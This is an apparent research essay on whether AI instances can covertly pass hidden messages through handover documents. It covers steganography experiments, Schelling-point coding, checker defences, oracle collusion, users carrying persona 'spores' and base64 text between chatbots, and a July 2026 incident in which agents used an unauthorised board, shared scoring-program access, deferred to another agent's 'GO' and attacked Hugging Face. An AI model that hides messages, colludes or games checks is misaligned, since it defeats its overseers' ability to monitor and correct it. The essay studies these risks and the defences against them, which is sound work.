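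Studies of how much people edit AI text mostly involve essays and marketing copy. In *Product vs. Process* (2025), students of English as a foreign language wrote 39 compositions with chatbots. On average, 83.7 percent of the text came from the AI, and students inserted their own words in 6.7 places. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), freelance writers drafted marketing texts with a chatbot and changed the drafts a little more than a light proofread would. Their final versions averaged 0.84 in similarity to the drafts, on a scale where 1 means identical.

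People do not always rely on the model so heavily. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), 55 people could use a model when writing an essay. Of these, 28 generated less than 40 percent of the text with it, and 12 refused to generate the essay with it at all.

Much of a model's style survives even deliberate editing. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) asked people to revise model-written drafts until the drafts sounded like their own writing. The revisions brought the drafts closer to the participants' style, but the results were still much more like the model's writing than like what the same people wrote without help. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) similarly finds that more than 10 percent of scholarly papers contain telltale levels of words that models tend to overuse, even though the papers' authors could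 have changed those words.

A text still sounds like ChatGPT after someone rewrites a third of its sentences, but a single change may break a ten-bit code hidden in it. These studies therefore make it likely that an edited document keeps some trace of the model that wrote it, but they don't show that an exact message would survive the editing.

A handover document probably gets less editing than any of these texts, because nobody else will judge the user's prose and awkward sentences don't matter when the reader is a machine. Where companies have built this kind of copying into their products, the instructions also discourage editing. Anthropic's export prompt, which Willison (2026) reproduces, tells the old chatbot not to "summarize, group, or omit any entries", and Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* tells users to copy the full output.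 A person who follows these steps can move pages of text from one company's model to another's without reading any of it.

### What the sender does not know

The instance that writes the document has no information about whether the user will pass the text on, how soon, or to which model. It also gets no reply unless the user brings one back. The choice of model matters a great deal because, as Tailor and colleagues found, one model may miss a message that another reads easily. Delay matters too, because a company may replace the model in the meantime, and the successor may fill gaps in a code differently.

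These doubts compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the user passes on half of all such documents, copies four out of five of those closely enough, and gives half of those copies to the right model. Then only one payload in five arrives in a form that the receiver might be able to read.

A sender could make up for this by putting the same payload into every document. If each payload has a one-in-five chance of arriving, the probability that at least one of ten arrives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The ICML organisers relied on the same arithmetic when they marked every paper and checked which phrases came back. But a model that repeated a payload across many documents would make it easier to detect, and repetition would not help with a message that matters only to one project.

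Sometimes the user removes part of the uncertainty. In the export prompt, the user begins by telling the old chatbot that they are moving to another service, which shows that the text will go to a rival's model. Likewise, a request for "a handover for a new chat" shows that a model will read the text. But the user can't tell the first instance how to make the second look for a hidden message.

### The personas that users carried between chatbots

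*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez (September 2025), describes the closest known case of people carrying unreadable text between chatbots. After reports of "AI psychosis", Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with the people affected. She searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and avoided AI help in case it corrupted the results.

Lopez found users who posted on behalf of a persona, a character their chatbot had taken on. The personas claimed to be self-aware and shared an almost religious interest in spirals and recursion, so she called them Spiral Personas. The vast majority of cases seemed to start with ChatGPT 4o, and they became common in April 2025.

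Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. Seeds, as Lopez calls them, are short prompts shared online that bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. She tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time. Spores are collections of information that define one persona, so that a user can continue with it in a new chat or on another company's model. A spore is much like a handover document, but for a character instead of a project. Users shared guides for non-technical people on how to make spores, but most kept their own spores for themselves.

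One commenter on the post recalls making something similar to save space. While feeding transcripts from one model to another, this person asked the chatbot to condense itself into a "personality sigil". The commenter says that the text brought back the same persona on models from several companies, but that models that reason before answering tended to drop it. This is weak evidence because it relies on one person's memory of a period they describe as an altered mental state.

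Users also replied to one another with text copied from their chatbots, which let two chatbots converse through their users. Lopez's follow-up article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), quotes a comment in which one user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." Messages often began and ended with elaborate call signs. Lopez thinks these partly served to show the user which part to copy, which would also help a message survive partial pasting.

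### Base64 and messages in symbols

In one such exchange, the chatbots first sent each other a few lines of pseudocode (a rough sketch of a program) describing base64, a standard encoding that anyone can decode in seconds with a free tool. They then wrote the rest of the conversation in base64. Parts of the text were corrupted and the spelling got much worse, so the chatbots seem to have encoded it without a tool. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were pasting.

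When she decoded the messages, she found ground rules that called for nonviolence and for the protection of children and of "memory", which she takes to mean the spores. A later message, which she published in the CivAI article, set out a plan for spreading the personas through three short posts a day on X and one comment a day on Reddit. New recruits were to start by pasting a prompt into several AI systems and reporting back. The article gives no sign that anyone carried out this plan, and Lopez describes the personas' schemes of this kind as silly and not very realistic. Still, people had passed along a message containing instructions for people, probably without reading it.

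Other messages consisted almost entirely of emojis and alchemical symbols. To find out how much meaning they carried, Lopez gave one to several models and told them only that it was intended for an AI. She had to repeat some trials because she had left out a symbol at the beginning and the numbers in a list, a mistake any human carrier can make.

Most of the translations included a warning, a process of repair and something about minds that should not be confined. But Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an essay on the soul, while Kimi K2, a Chinese model, found advice on protecting human imagination from machines and on taking careful minutes before publishing. Claude Sonnet 4 denied that the message meant anything. Lopez concluded that something was getting across but that "the fidelity is rather poor". She didn't find this very mysterious, since the emojis mostly stood for what they depict and the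 mathematical signs served as rough grammar. A message like this can convey a mood, but a model couldn't reliably use it to tell the next session which of five problems to work on first.

The base64 exchange is good evidence that some people will carry text they can't read at sight, which weakens the argument that a person in the middle will stop anything suspicious. But the text was visibly encoded, and the users could have decoded it or refused to paste it. They took part willingly, and many had come to care about the persona. Someone who wants a budgeting tool to work would be more likely to ask why half the handover document was encoded. Lopez also says these personas and their users ran many experiments with real steganography, mostly to let AIs communicate in ways humans couldn't read, but that it is unclear how well they worked.

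Her collection is also limited because she looked for striking cases among people who posted in public. She found only a few full transcripts, so it is often impossible to tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested an idea. Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, raised similar complaints. One called the claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic "deeply unsupported". The post now says only that most cases "seem parasitic in nature to me".

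Lopez also did not establish that the instances had a shared plan. She says it is not yet clear whether the personas had a coherent ideology or just similar themes. One commenter compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in the same way. On this view, each model can already adopt such a persona, and the seed only triggers it. Another commenter found that a homemade seed seemed to work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is consistent with this view. If this view is right, a persona's reappearance in a second session is weak evidence of how much information the text carried.

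### What the users believed

The blogger nostalgebraist objected in the comments that Lopez had left out the users' reasons. People who believed that a sentient being in distress needed their help would naturally post strange text on its behalf, and "parasite" would be a poor word for what might just be misguided altruism. Nostalgebraist compared the post to an account of Christianity that describes churches and Bible readings in detail but never mentions what Christians believe.

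Lopez agreed that most of the users took the personas' ideas at least somewhat seriously and acted out of altruism and curiosity, but she thought an inflated sense of their own importance, encouraged by the chatbots, also played a part. She didn't think these motives settled whether the personas were parasitic. She wrote that the cordyceps fungus would still be a parasite even if an infected ant felt happy and wanted to share the feeling.

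For hidden messages, nostalgebraist's point is probably the more important one. If these users pasted unreadable text because they believed in its author, their behaviour is a poor guide to what an ordinary user would do with a visible cipher. It also has little bearing on steganography, where users need no such belief because they don't know there is a message.

### Later work on the personas

Lopez noticed that many personas used the word "ache" for the lack of continuity between chats. Nyx (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, disputes that such similarities point to something the chatbots have in common beyond their training. Nyx argues that the models had learned from much the same text and that users spread the vocabulary further by posting it. Models released later may also have trained on those posts. To separate these explanations, Nyx suggests training two models that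 differ only in whether their data includes the spiral material, then asking both about the gap between chats. Two instances that appeared to share a secret code might likewise have picked it up from the same web pages.

*Persona Parasitology* argues that it is the text pattern that spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Some texts make people want to copy them, and those texts become more common whether or not any chatbot intends it. A persona could then be sincere and friendly while the text that produces it spreads aggressively, like a chain letter. The post predicts that different versions will emerge for different routes, including messages between AIs that encourage more such messages. It says that if the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against its view.

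Lopez's follow-up for CivAI estimates that the personas started some kind of project in about 30 percent of cases, and that about half of the accounts she tracked stopped posting such material after OpenAI retired ChatGPT 4o in August 2025. She does not give the number of accounts.

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied the conversation records themselves in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They examined delusional thinking rather than text passed between chatbots, but similar logs from the base64 exchange would show who suggested the code and whether the users ever asked what the encoded text meant.

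## Reading a message without an agreed code

Suppose the handover document for the budgeting tool carries a hidden message, and the user pastes the document unchanged into a new session. The second instance receives a description of the project and a request to continue the work. To read the message, it has to detect that there is one and then work out the code from little more than the text.

Noticing a hidden message is hard because every document is full of meaningless patterns, such as the first letters of headings or the order of items in a list. An instance that checked every such pattern for a hidden meaning would find nothing in almost every document that people paste. Researchers usually remove this difficulty by telling the receiving model that a text contains or may contain a hidden message. Their success rates therefore show how well a model works out a code, but not whether it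 would have looked for one unprompted.

### Choices that both sides find obvious

Two parties who cannot talk can still agree if one option stands out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling described such options, now called focal points or Schelling points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person only had to expect that the other would think of the station too.

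Schelling also asked 42 people to name heads or tails and to try to give the same answer as a partner. Thirty-six of them chose heads. Economists measure this kind of success with a coordination index, which is the probability that two people drawn at random from the group made the same choice:

CI = Σ mₐ(mₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of people, mₐ is how many of them chose option a, and the sum runs over the options. For Schelling's group it comes to (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75. People who tossed a coin would have matched half the time.

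Copies of one model should be good at this, because they had the same training and an option that stands out to one will probably stand out to another. In 2024 Motwani and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was working with a copy of itself and asked it to name an encoding scheme that the copy would also name. With the randomness in its answers set to zero, it matched the copy 40 percent of the time. One of its answers was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter three places along the alphabet. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so the percentage matters less than the fact that it chose one of the first ciphers anyone would think of.

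But an instance needs more than the name of a scheme to read a message. If both instances think of an acrostic, they still have to agree on whether it runs through the headings or the sentences, where it starts, and whether the title counts. Suppose two copies pick the same kind of scheme 80 percent of the time and then independently match on each of five such details 70 percent of the time. They will agree on everything only 0.8 × 0.7⁵, or about 13 percent, of the time. Real models seem to have the same trouble. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude instances often chose the same broad kind of scheme but in most settings almost never matched on every detail.

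Feedback helps a great deal. For *Scales of AI Covert Communication*, a student project at MIT, Ding, Engels and Yang gave two instances of Gemini 2.0 Flash the same secret number as a key. One instance had to encrypt another number between 1 and 32, and the other had to decrypt it. The prompt told them to choose the procedure a recipient would be most likely to use. At first they succeeded 40 percent of the time, or 55 percent when they could answer with a formula for a program to calculate. After twenty rounds, in which each instance learned only whether the last attempt had worked, they succeeded 95 percent of the time. Without a program to help, Gemini and Meta's Llama did worse with each other than either did with itself.

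This was a visible cipher with a key supplied, so it doesn't test hiding. It does show how much of the success came from the later rounds, whereas a pasted handover document allows only a first attempt.

### Knowing when a rule has worked

A receiver can try several rules, provided it can tell when one of them has worked. It can tell if the payload is ordinary language, because random letters rarely form a readable phrase. The instruction "start with the tax table" has twenty letters, and there are about 2⁹⁴ strings of that length. If English carries about 1.5 bits per letter, which is a generous estimate, only around 2³⁰ of those strings are readable. A wrong rule that produced random letters would then give a readable phrase about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts, so a receiver that finds one can be nearly certain that it did not arise by chance.

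A very short payload, which is the easiest kind to hide, gives no such confirmation and is therefore the hardest to read without prior agreement. If one bit means "proceed" or "wait", every rule the receiver tries will produce one of those answers, and nothing in the text shows which rule the sender used.

Without an agreed code, the sender has to write a longer message so that the receiver can recognise it, which gives a monitor more to find.

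Codebreakers rely on the same property of language. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* describes how Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a picture of a military letter from 1809 with 24 rows of numbers, letters and invented symbols. Astra found a partial key that nobody had connected with the letter, then wrote a program to work out the rest. Such programs make random changes to a trial key and mostly keep the ones that bring the decoded text closer to readable language.

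A strong model with tools can therefore work out a much harder code than an acrostic. But the rows of symbols were plainly a cipher and Church had asked for a solution, while a model reading a handover document has neither hint.

### Fifty phrases hidden in pictures

The best evidence on codes without prior agreement comes from an experiment with pictures. Bryan Chan and three colleagues at the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship published it on the forum LessWrong on 21 October 2026, according to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026). They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fifty short phrases, including names, instructions and quotations, in fifteen languages. Fable had to hide each phrase in an ordinary-looking picture it drew, without writing the phrase out, and the researchers didn't tell it how.

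A separate Fable session then received a screenshot of each picture, but not the code that drew it. The session had to decide whether the picture held a message and, if so, what the message was. It recovered 39 of the 50 phrases, and GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. When the models swapped roles, Fable recovered 42 of the 50 phrases Astra had hidden.

The French technology site Clubic reports that Fable used height in 33 pictures, with a taller building or a higher star standing for a later letter of the alphabet. It drew a city at night 23 times, with one building for each letter and one group of buildings for each word. It also added scenery for marks outside the alphabet, using a footbridge between two towers as a hyphen in a French phrase and sloping roofs as the accents.

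One picture showed stars above a mountain lake. The session that decoded it wrote a short program to measure the stars and found that their vertical positions were all multiples of five, which would be very unlikely in real scenery. The stars spelled "The monster acts on the moonshine module" when read from left to right.

Astra never used height to encode messages when it had the same instructions as Fable. It preferred Morse code, which it used in 18 pictures, and also made acrostics from names in the drawings. Yet it read most of Fable's height codes. So the two models didn't need to share a favourite method, which a focal point in Schelling's sense would require. The reader only had to try the sender's method, and the phrases were long enough for it to tell when it had found the right one. It also helped that the methods were familiar. According to Heute's *KI versteckt geheime Botschaften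 in Bildern*, neither model invented an entirely new way of encoding.

The results give no evidence that copies of one model read each other's messages better than a different model does. Astra recovered five more of Fable's phrases than Fable did, but with fifty pictures that difference could easily be due to chance.

These percentages can't safely be applied to copied text, because the decoding sessions were told that a picture might contain a message, though they were also told not to assume so. According to Clubic, Gizmodo reported that someone who tried the star picture without such a prompt had to ask very leading questions before Fable and Astra found the sentence. One person's attempt doesn't give a rate, but it suggests that these models may find it harder to notice a message than to decode it.

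A picture also gives a model far more freedom to hide a message than a handover document does. The buildings in an imaginary city can be any height, so Fable could use the whole skyline for the message. The sentence in the stars has 34 letters. To hide it in the first letters of sentences in a handover document, a model would need 34 sentences that each begin with the right letter and still explain the budgeting tool.

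Chan and colleagues saw no immediate danger, partly because anyone who watches the programs a model runs can easily tell that it is decoding something. The same is true of some chat relays, where a user might see the new session measuring every sentence of a handover document and have good reason to ask why. But the researchers had difficulty spotting the encoded phrases, and a user who looks only at the finished answer may not see the measuring.

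### Where attempts in text break down

An older experiment with text shows which steps fail. Researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, a list of numbers to use as a key and asked it to hide a short message in a harmless text. The model chose the text and the method. Another instance received the key and the text but not the method, and neither instance could run programs. The researchers sorted the failures by step: encoding the message, using the key, noticing the message, finding the method and applying it.

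The sender caused much of the trouble. It often made simple encoding mistakes, and it often ignored the key, so a reader without the key was no worse off than one who had it. The receiver couldn't always work out the method, but it succeeded surprisingly often by trying different methods until something readable appeared. Once it knew the method, it rarely failed to apply it.

In a related test with a key supplied, DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded o3-mini's messages as well as o3-mini did. Using the same model to send and read messages mattered somewhat more when the sender also had to make up the key. GPT-4.1 could then decode about half of its own messages, and other models decoded fewer of them. After further training on a narrow set of texts, GPT-4.1 preferred one key that no other model guessed.

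These results are well over a year old, and some are probably out of date. Models that can run programs no longer need to do the encoding themselves, and Fable's decoding sessions in 2026 used a program. The difficulty of settling on an unusual key may last longer, because it depends on what other models would also think of rather than on careful arithmetic.

Researchers who train agents to cooperate measure how private a convention is by comparing how well agents do with their training partners and with strangers, as *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) explains. If agents do much better with their partners, the partners share something the strangers lack. The same comparison for Fable's pictures gives 78 percent for another Fable session and 88 percent for Astra, so it shows no sign of a private convention.

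The texts Tailor and colleagues collected from Gemini look very different, with a gap of 87 percentage points between Gemini and GPT. But Gemini's convention was private mainly because it was unfamiliar to the other models, since Claude could read most of a sample once it had an explanation. Such a convention can hide a message from a user who has never heard of it, but only until somebody describes it.

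### Asking another copy to check

If a fresh instance can guess the code from the document alone, so can another fresh instance of the same model. As a defence, the user could therefore open one and ask it to look for a hidden message. *how dangerous is encoded reasoning* makes a similar point about a sender and receiver who share no key and have to rely on a focal point. An eavesdropper can pretend to be one of them and ask the other to choose a focal point.

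A little arithmetic shows how strong the argument is. Let q be the chance that a fresh instance reads the message in a particular document, and suppose that the user shows the document to k separate checkers before passing it on. If the checkers have the same chance as the receiver and report what they find, the probability that the receiver reads the message and every checker misses it is

q(1 − q)ᵏ.

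A checker will probably catch a clear message (high q), and the receiver will probably miss a faint one (low q). With k checkers, the sender does best when q = 1/(k + 1). Even then, the message gets past one checker and reaches the receiver at most 25 percent of the time. The limit falls to about 10.5 percent with three checkers and about 4 percent with nine. It applies to each document separately, so a sender can't get around it by making some messages clear and others faint.

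The checkers should do better than this in practice, because the user tells them to look for a message and the receiver gets no such hint. A code that anyone can guess has almost no steganographic gap, since a reader who knows the code has little advantage over an equally able reader who doesn't.

Checkers can also find meaning that isn't there. When Lopez asked several models to translate a message in symbols, one found advice about taking minutes. A specific phrase that two checkers find separately is therefore stronger evidence than one checker's interpretation.

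The argument depends on the checker having everything the receiver has, and often it doesn't. Some chat products remember details about a user between conversations, and a session inside a project may have access to the project's files. If the sender and the receiver both have this material, it can supply what the document leaves out, and a checker that sees only the document will be at a disadvantage. The obvious remedy is to run the check in the same account, with the same files and tools as the receiver.

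The choice of checking model matters for the same reason. A user who had Claude check the texts Gemini wrote for Tailor and colleagues would have passed nearly all of them as clean. The checking model has to be at least as good at reading the code as the model that will receive the document.

A more awkward problem is that the checker may not report what it finds, because it is a copy of the model the user suspects. If that model had a reason to write a hidden message, its copy might have a reason to conceal it. The two would need no agreed code to coordinate on this, since denying that anything is hidden is an obvious answer.

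The user could plant a message and see whether the checker reports it. That would catch a checker that never reports anything, but not one that recognises the planted message as a test. Another company's model has less reason to protect the sender, and Astra's success with Fable's pictures shows that an outsider can sometimes read a code. But an outsider is more likely to miss a convention that only copies of one model find natural. A copy of the sender's model may therefore be the best at reading the message but the least trustworthy in reporting it, and no single choice of checker removes both problems.

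### Traits that pass through training data

Some information can pass between models without either reading a message. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists and asked it about its favourite animal. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

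The lists contain no code for "owl" that a reader could look up. The trait passes through training, because the model that writes the numbers and the model that learns from them start with the same internal settings, called weights. Giving the first model its trait shifts its weights slightly, which leaves small traces in everything it writes. When the second model learns to imitate the numbers, its weights move in a similar direction and it picks up the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small training step. In their experiments, the effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

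This channel works through training, and pasting text into a chat doesn't train the model that reads it. Copies of one model do share their starting weights, and a person reading the numbers would find nothing, but when Cloud and colleagues put the numbers into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the trait. A company might later train a model on conversations that include a handover document, but that document would be a tiny part of the data, whereas the experiments used about ten thousand examples from one source. The channel also carries general tendencies, such as a preference for owls, rather than specific instructions, such as which of five open problems to solve first.

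## Why an instance would send a message, and whether any does so unasked

Most of the hidden messages described so far exist because somebody asked for them. Tailor and colleagues told their models to hide a phrase, and Chan and colleagues told Fable to hide phrases in its pictures. Such experiments measure what a model can do, but not whether it is inclined to do it unasked. They don't establish whether the session that writes the budgeting tool's handover document would add a hidden message when the user has only asked for a handover.

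The ability to hide messages and the inclination to send them can develop separately. A model might be able to hide thirty bits and never do so. If a model were inclined to send messages before it could hide them well, people would probably notice its clumsy attempts.

### Where the inclination could come from

An instance might send a message to advance a goal that all copies of the model share. Copies have the same weights, so if training gave one a goal that extended beyond its conversation, such as keeping the model in service, the others would have it too. One instance could then serve that goal by telling another something useful, even if the sender gained nothing.

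But copies can have the same goal without having any reason to help each other, like two students who each want the top mark in the class. A copy whose goal is a high rating for its own answer has no reason to help the copy in the next session get one. Copies have a reason to cooperate only if they share a goal about the world that any of them can advance.

Training that rewards joint success could more directly produce an inclination to send messages. If a company trains several instances together and scores them on the result, wording that lets one instance help another tends to raise the score, so training makes that wording more common, whether or not a person reading the exchange would understand it.

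A model might also be imitating stories. Language models first learn by predicting text, which includes plenty of fiction about machines that communicate without their makers' knowledge. A model could write a secret note to its successor because that is what usually comes next in such a story. If imitation is the cause, these notes should appear mainly in conversations that already resemble the story, as those of Lopez's users often did, and rarely in conversations about subjects like household budgets, where a real goal should still have effects.

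### Oracles that cooperate through their readers

An older argument in AI safety describes how separate systems could cooperate through the people who read their answers. It concerns oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. This restriction is meant to make a dangerous system safe. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would still have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers, because that could give them more control over the world.

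A design called the counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the motive. The oracle makes a prediction, and a random device occasionally erases it before anybody reads it. The oracle receives a reward only for erased predictions, based on how well they match what happens later. It gets no reward for predictions that people read, so it has no incentive to influence them.

This reasoning can fail when there are two oracles. Suppose A and B run at the same time, and each can give either an honest prediction or a dangerous answer that leads people to build a hostile AI. If people read A's dangerous answer, A earns nothing from it. But if the device has erased B's answer, the hostile AI can arrange events so that B earns a full reward, provided B also gave the dangerous answer. B's dangerous answer can help A in the same way. Each oracle can therefore raise the other's reward in a case where its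 own reward is not at stake.

Let ε be the chance that the device erases an answer, independently for each oracle. Only the cases in which A's own answer disappears matter to A. In a fraction ε of these, B's answer disappears too, and honesty earns A an extra reward h. In the remaining fraction, 1 − ε, people read B's answer. If B gave the dangerous answer, A gets an extra reward d for having done the same. When B is dangerous, it therefore pays A to be dangerous too if

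(1 − ε)d > εh, or d > hε/(1 − ε).

If the device erases one answer in a hundred, d only has to be slightly more than a hundredth of h. But when B is honest, A does best by being honest too. The oracles could settle into either pattern, and the rewards alone don't determine which.

Each expects the other to reason the same way, which could tip them towards the dangerous pattern. If B runs the same program as A, A can treat its own conclusion as a good guide to B's. Both may earn more if both are dangerous, so each may choose the dangerous answer without communicating. This kind of cooperation is known as superrationality.

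An oracle that considered only the effects of its own answer would not reason this way, and two such oracles could remain honest. But if one of them saw that its partner had committed to the dangerous answer, it could still give that answer too, because matching the partner would then earn more.

One proposed remedy is to have the oracle assume that all its copies give a harmless default answer and choose its own best answer accordingly. This blocks the deal but makes the oracle worse at decisions in general. It would betray its own copy even when both would gain from cooperating, and if it could design a successor, it would leave the rule out. The remedy also requires the oracle to know which copy it is, and it is unclear how to ensure this in a system that learned from examples.

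Simpler remedies change the conditions the oracles work under. If the device always erases all the oracles' answers together, no oracle can earn a reward when people have read another oracle's answer. If the oracles predict only a few minutes ahead, a hostile AI has very little time to reward them in return. Building a single oracle is not enough, because it might not know it is the only one.

Handover documents are closer to another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can give only very short answers. If several such oracles answer in turn and each sees the earlier answers, they can assemble a dangerous message that none of them could send alone. They don't have to predict that the others will reason alike, as long as the result rewards each oracle within the period it is optimizing for.

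Much of this doesn't apply to chatbots. The argument depends on a system that pursues a reward and a later event that can deliver it. A session that writes a handover document for a user gets no reward for it, and the next session has no way to give it one. Copies that already shared a goal could perhaps decide to cooperate without discussing it, since each could predict what the other would do. But they would still have to arrive at the same code, and copies of a model often fail to do that.

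### What chat training rewards

The main objection to the idea that chatbots would send such messages is that ordinary chat training does not teach them to. A person or program scores the model's answer to a prompt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score does not depend on what another session might later do with the text, so a hidden message does not raise it, even if the message would have worked.

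For a common family of training methods, a short calculation shows this. Let m be the payload that an answer happens to carry, p(m) the probability that the model produces it, r the answer's score and b the average score. On average, training pushes the choice of payload by an amount proportional to

E[(r − b) ∇ log p(m)],

where ∇ log p(m) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make m more likely, and E is the average over many answers. If the score doesn't depend on m, this average is zero. If a payload makes the document slightly worse, the push is against it.

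The calculation no longer applies when a score depends on what a later instance does. Suppose a company trains a model on long jobs. Whenever the conversation fills up, the model summarises its work, and a copy of the model continues with only that summary. If the company scores the finished job, the wording of the summary affects the score. Most of the benefit would come from clear summaries, but training would also favour any wording that helped the copy more than its plain meaning would suggest.

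Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that badly chosen training rewards can lead models to send each other hidden signals without anyone asking them to. They designed their training to bring the behaviour out, so we can't infer from the result how often commercial training does the same. Such rewards don't always have this effect; Karpov and colleagues failed to produce it with a small Llama model.

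### Habits from multi-agent training

A model could also learn to send messages when they help in training, then keep sending them in settings where they don't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some evidence for this. OpenAI trains some models to divide a job among several agents, which are instances that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents exchange information through an official collaboration tool. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own channel.

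The channel often began when an agent left a note in shared storage, usually as its own memory aid. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone and started using the storage to communicate. OpenAI illustrates this with an invented message in which an agent offers the answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

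OpenAI believes the behaviour began when models generalised from their training with the collaboration tool. That is plausible, but testing it properly would require two models that differed only in whether they had that training. OpenAI also reports that later training reinforced the behaviour, which makes sense if agents scored higher when they received an answer. Those rewards may explain why the behaviour grew more serious. A chat model could inherit the habit, but ordinary chat training would not strengthen it.

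### Claude Opus 4's notes to later instances

Apollo Research found hidden notes when it tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. They are the best-known sign that a model is inclined to address other instances, and they count as unasked because nobody is known to have requested them.

The word "hidden" leaves open how the model concealed the messages. A model can hide a note by putting it where nobody is likely to look, which requires no code and is not steganography. It is also hard to tell why the model wrote the note. A model that has been told to stop at nothing, as in most of these tests, may write to its successor because the note serves the goal, or because the scenario resembles a story in which an AI would do that.

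### The message board of July 2026

The largest known case of unasked communication between instances took place at OpenAI in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found over six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

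OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board in software they all used and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

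Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and according to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The main board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed other agents using the same software and left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

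Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the program that scored the test, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

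The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, but judging by the numbers, a shared obstacle seems to have mattered more than loyalty to other instances. The agents wanted to fool the same scoring program, so a discovery by one could help them all. Loyalty seems to have played some part, since many agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and many risked their own success to gather information for the rest. One of these reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose.

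The cooperation also didn't depend on the agents being identical copies. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could read a message and reply, so they didn't have to predict one another's choices as the oracles did.

These replies also helped the agents establish conventions. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox for itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea and asked others to leave their replies in its mailbox. Other agents later copied the practice. Two sessions connected by a single handover document could not develop a convention this way.

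### How open the messages were

The messages were mostly abbreviated English that anyone with access to the board could read. Agents also sent thousands of files in encoded pieces, and Wijk and colleagues could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 they identified. This was not steganography, because the pieces were visibly encoded, using a standard way to send files as text. One agent called the board "a covert mailbox among agents", but its location made it covert, and the messages were not disguised as something else.

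Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding their actions from people. However, there was so much text that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they can't rule out that it missed or misreported clearer cases.

The people who need to know about a message can miss it even when it is readable. OpenAI says one of its teams had observed an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed or understand what it meant. A user who skims a handover document could similarly miss an open instruction.

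### What the receiving agents did

Agents that found the board often acted on what they read. During the main attack, over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems was wrong and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission and continued. OpenAI says it is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

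Some agents refused to join the attack, including one that reasoned it was "clearly unethical". Instances of the same model can therefore react differently to the same kind of message, which makes it harder for a sender to predict what a receiver will do.

None of the agents told a person what was happening, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A user who asks a fresh instance to check a handover document removes both obstacles, since reporting is then the task and the user is there to read the answer. Still, the agents' silence suggests that a receiving session that noticed a hidden message might not mention it unless asked.

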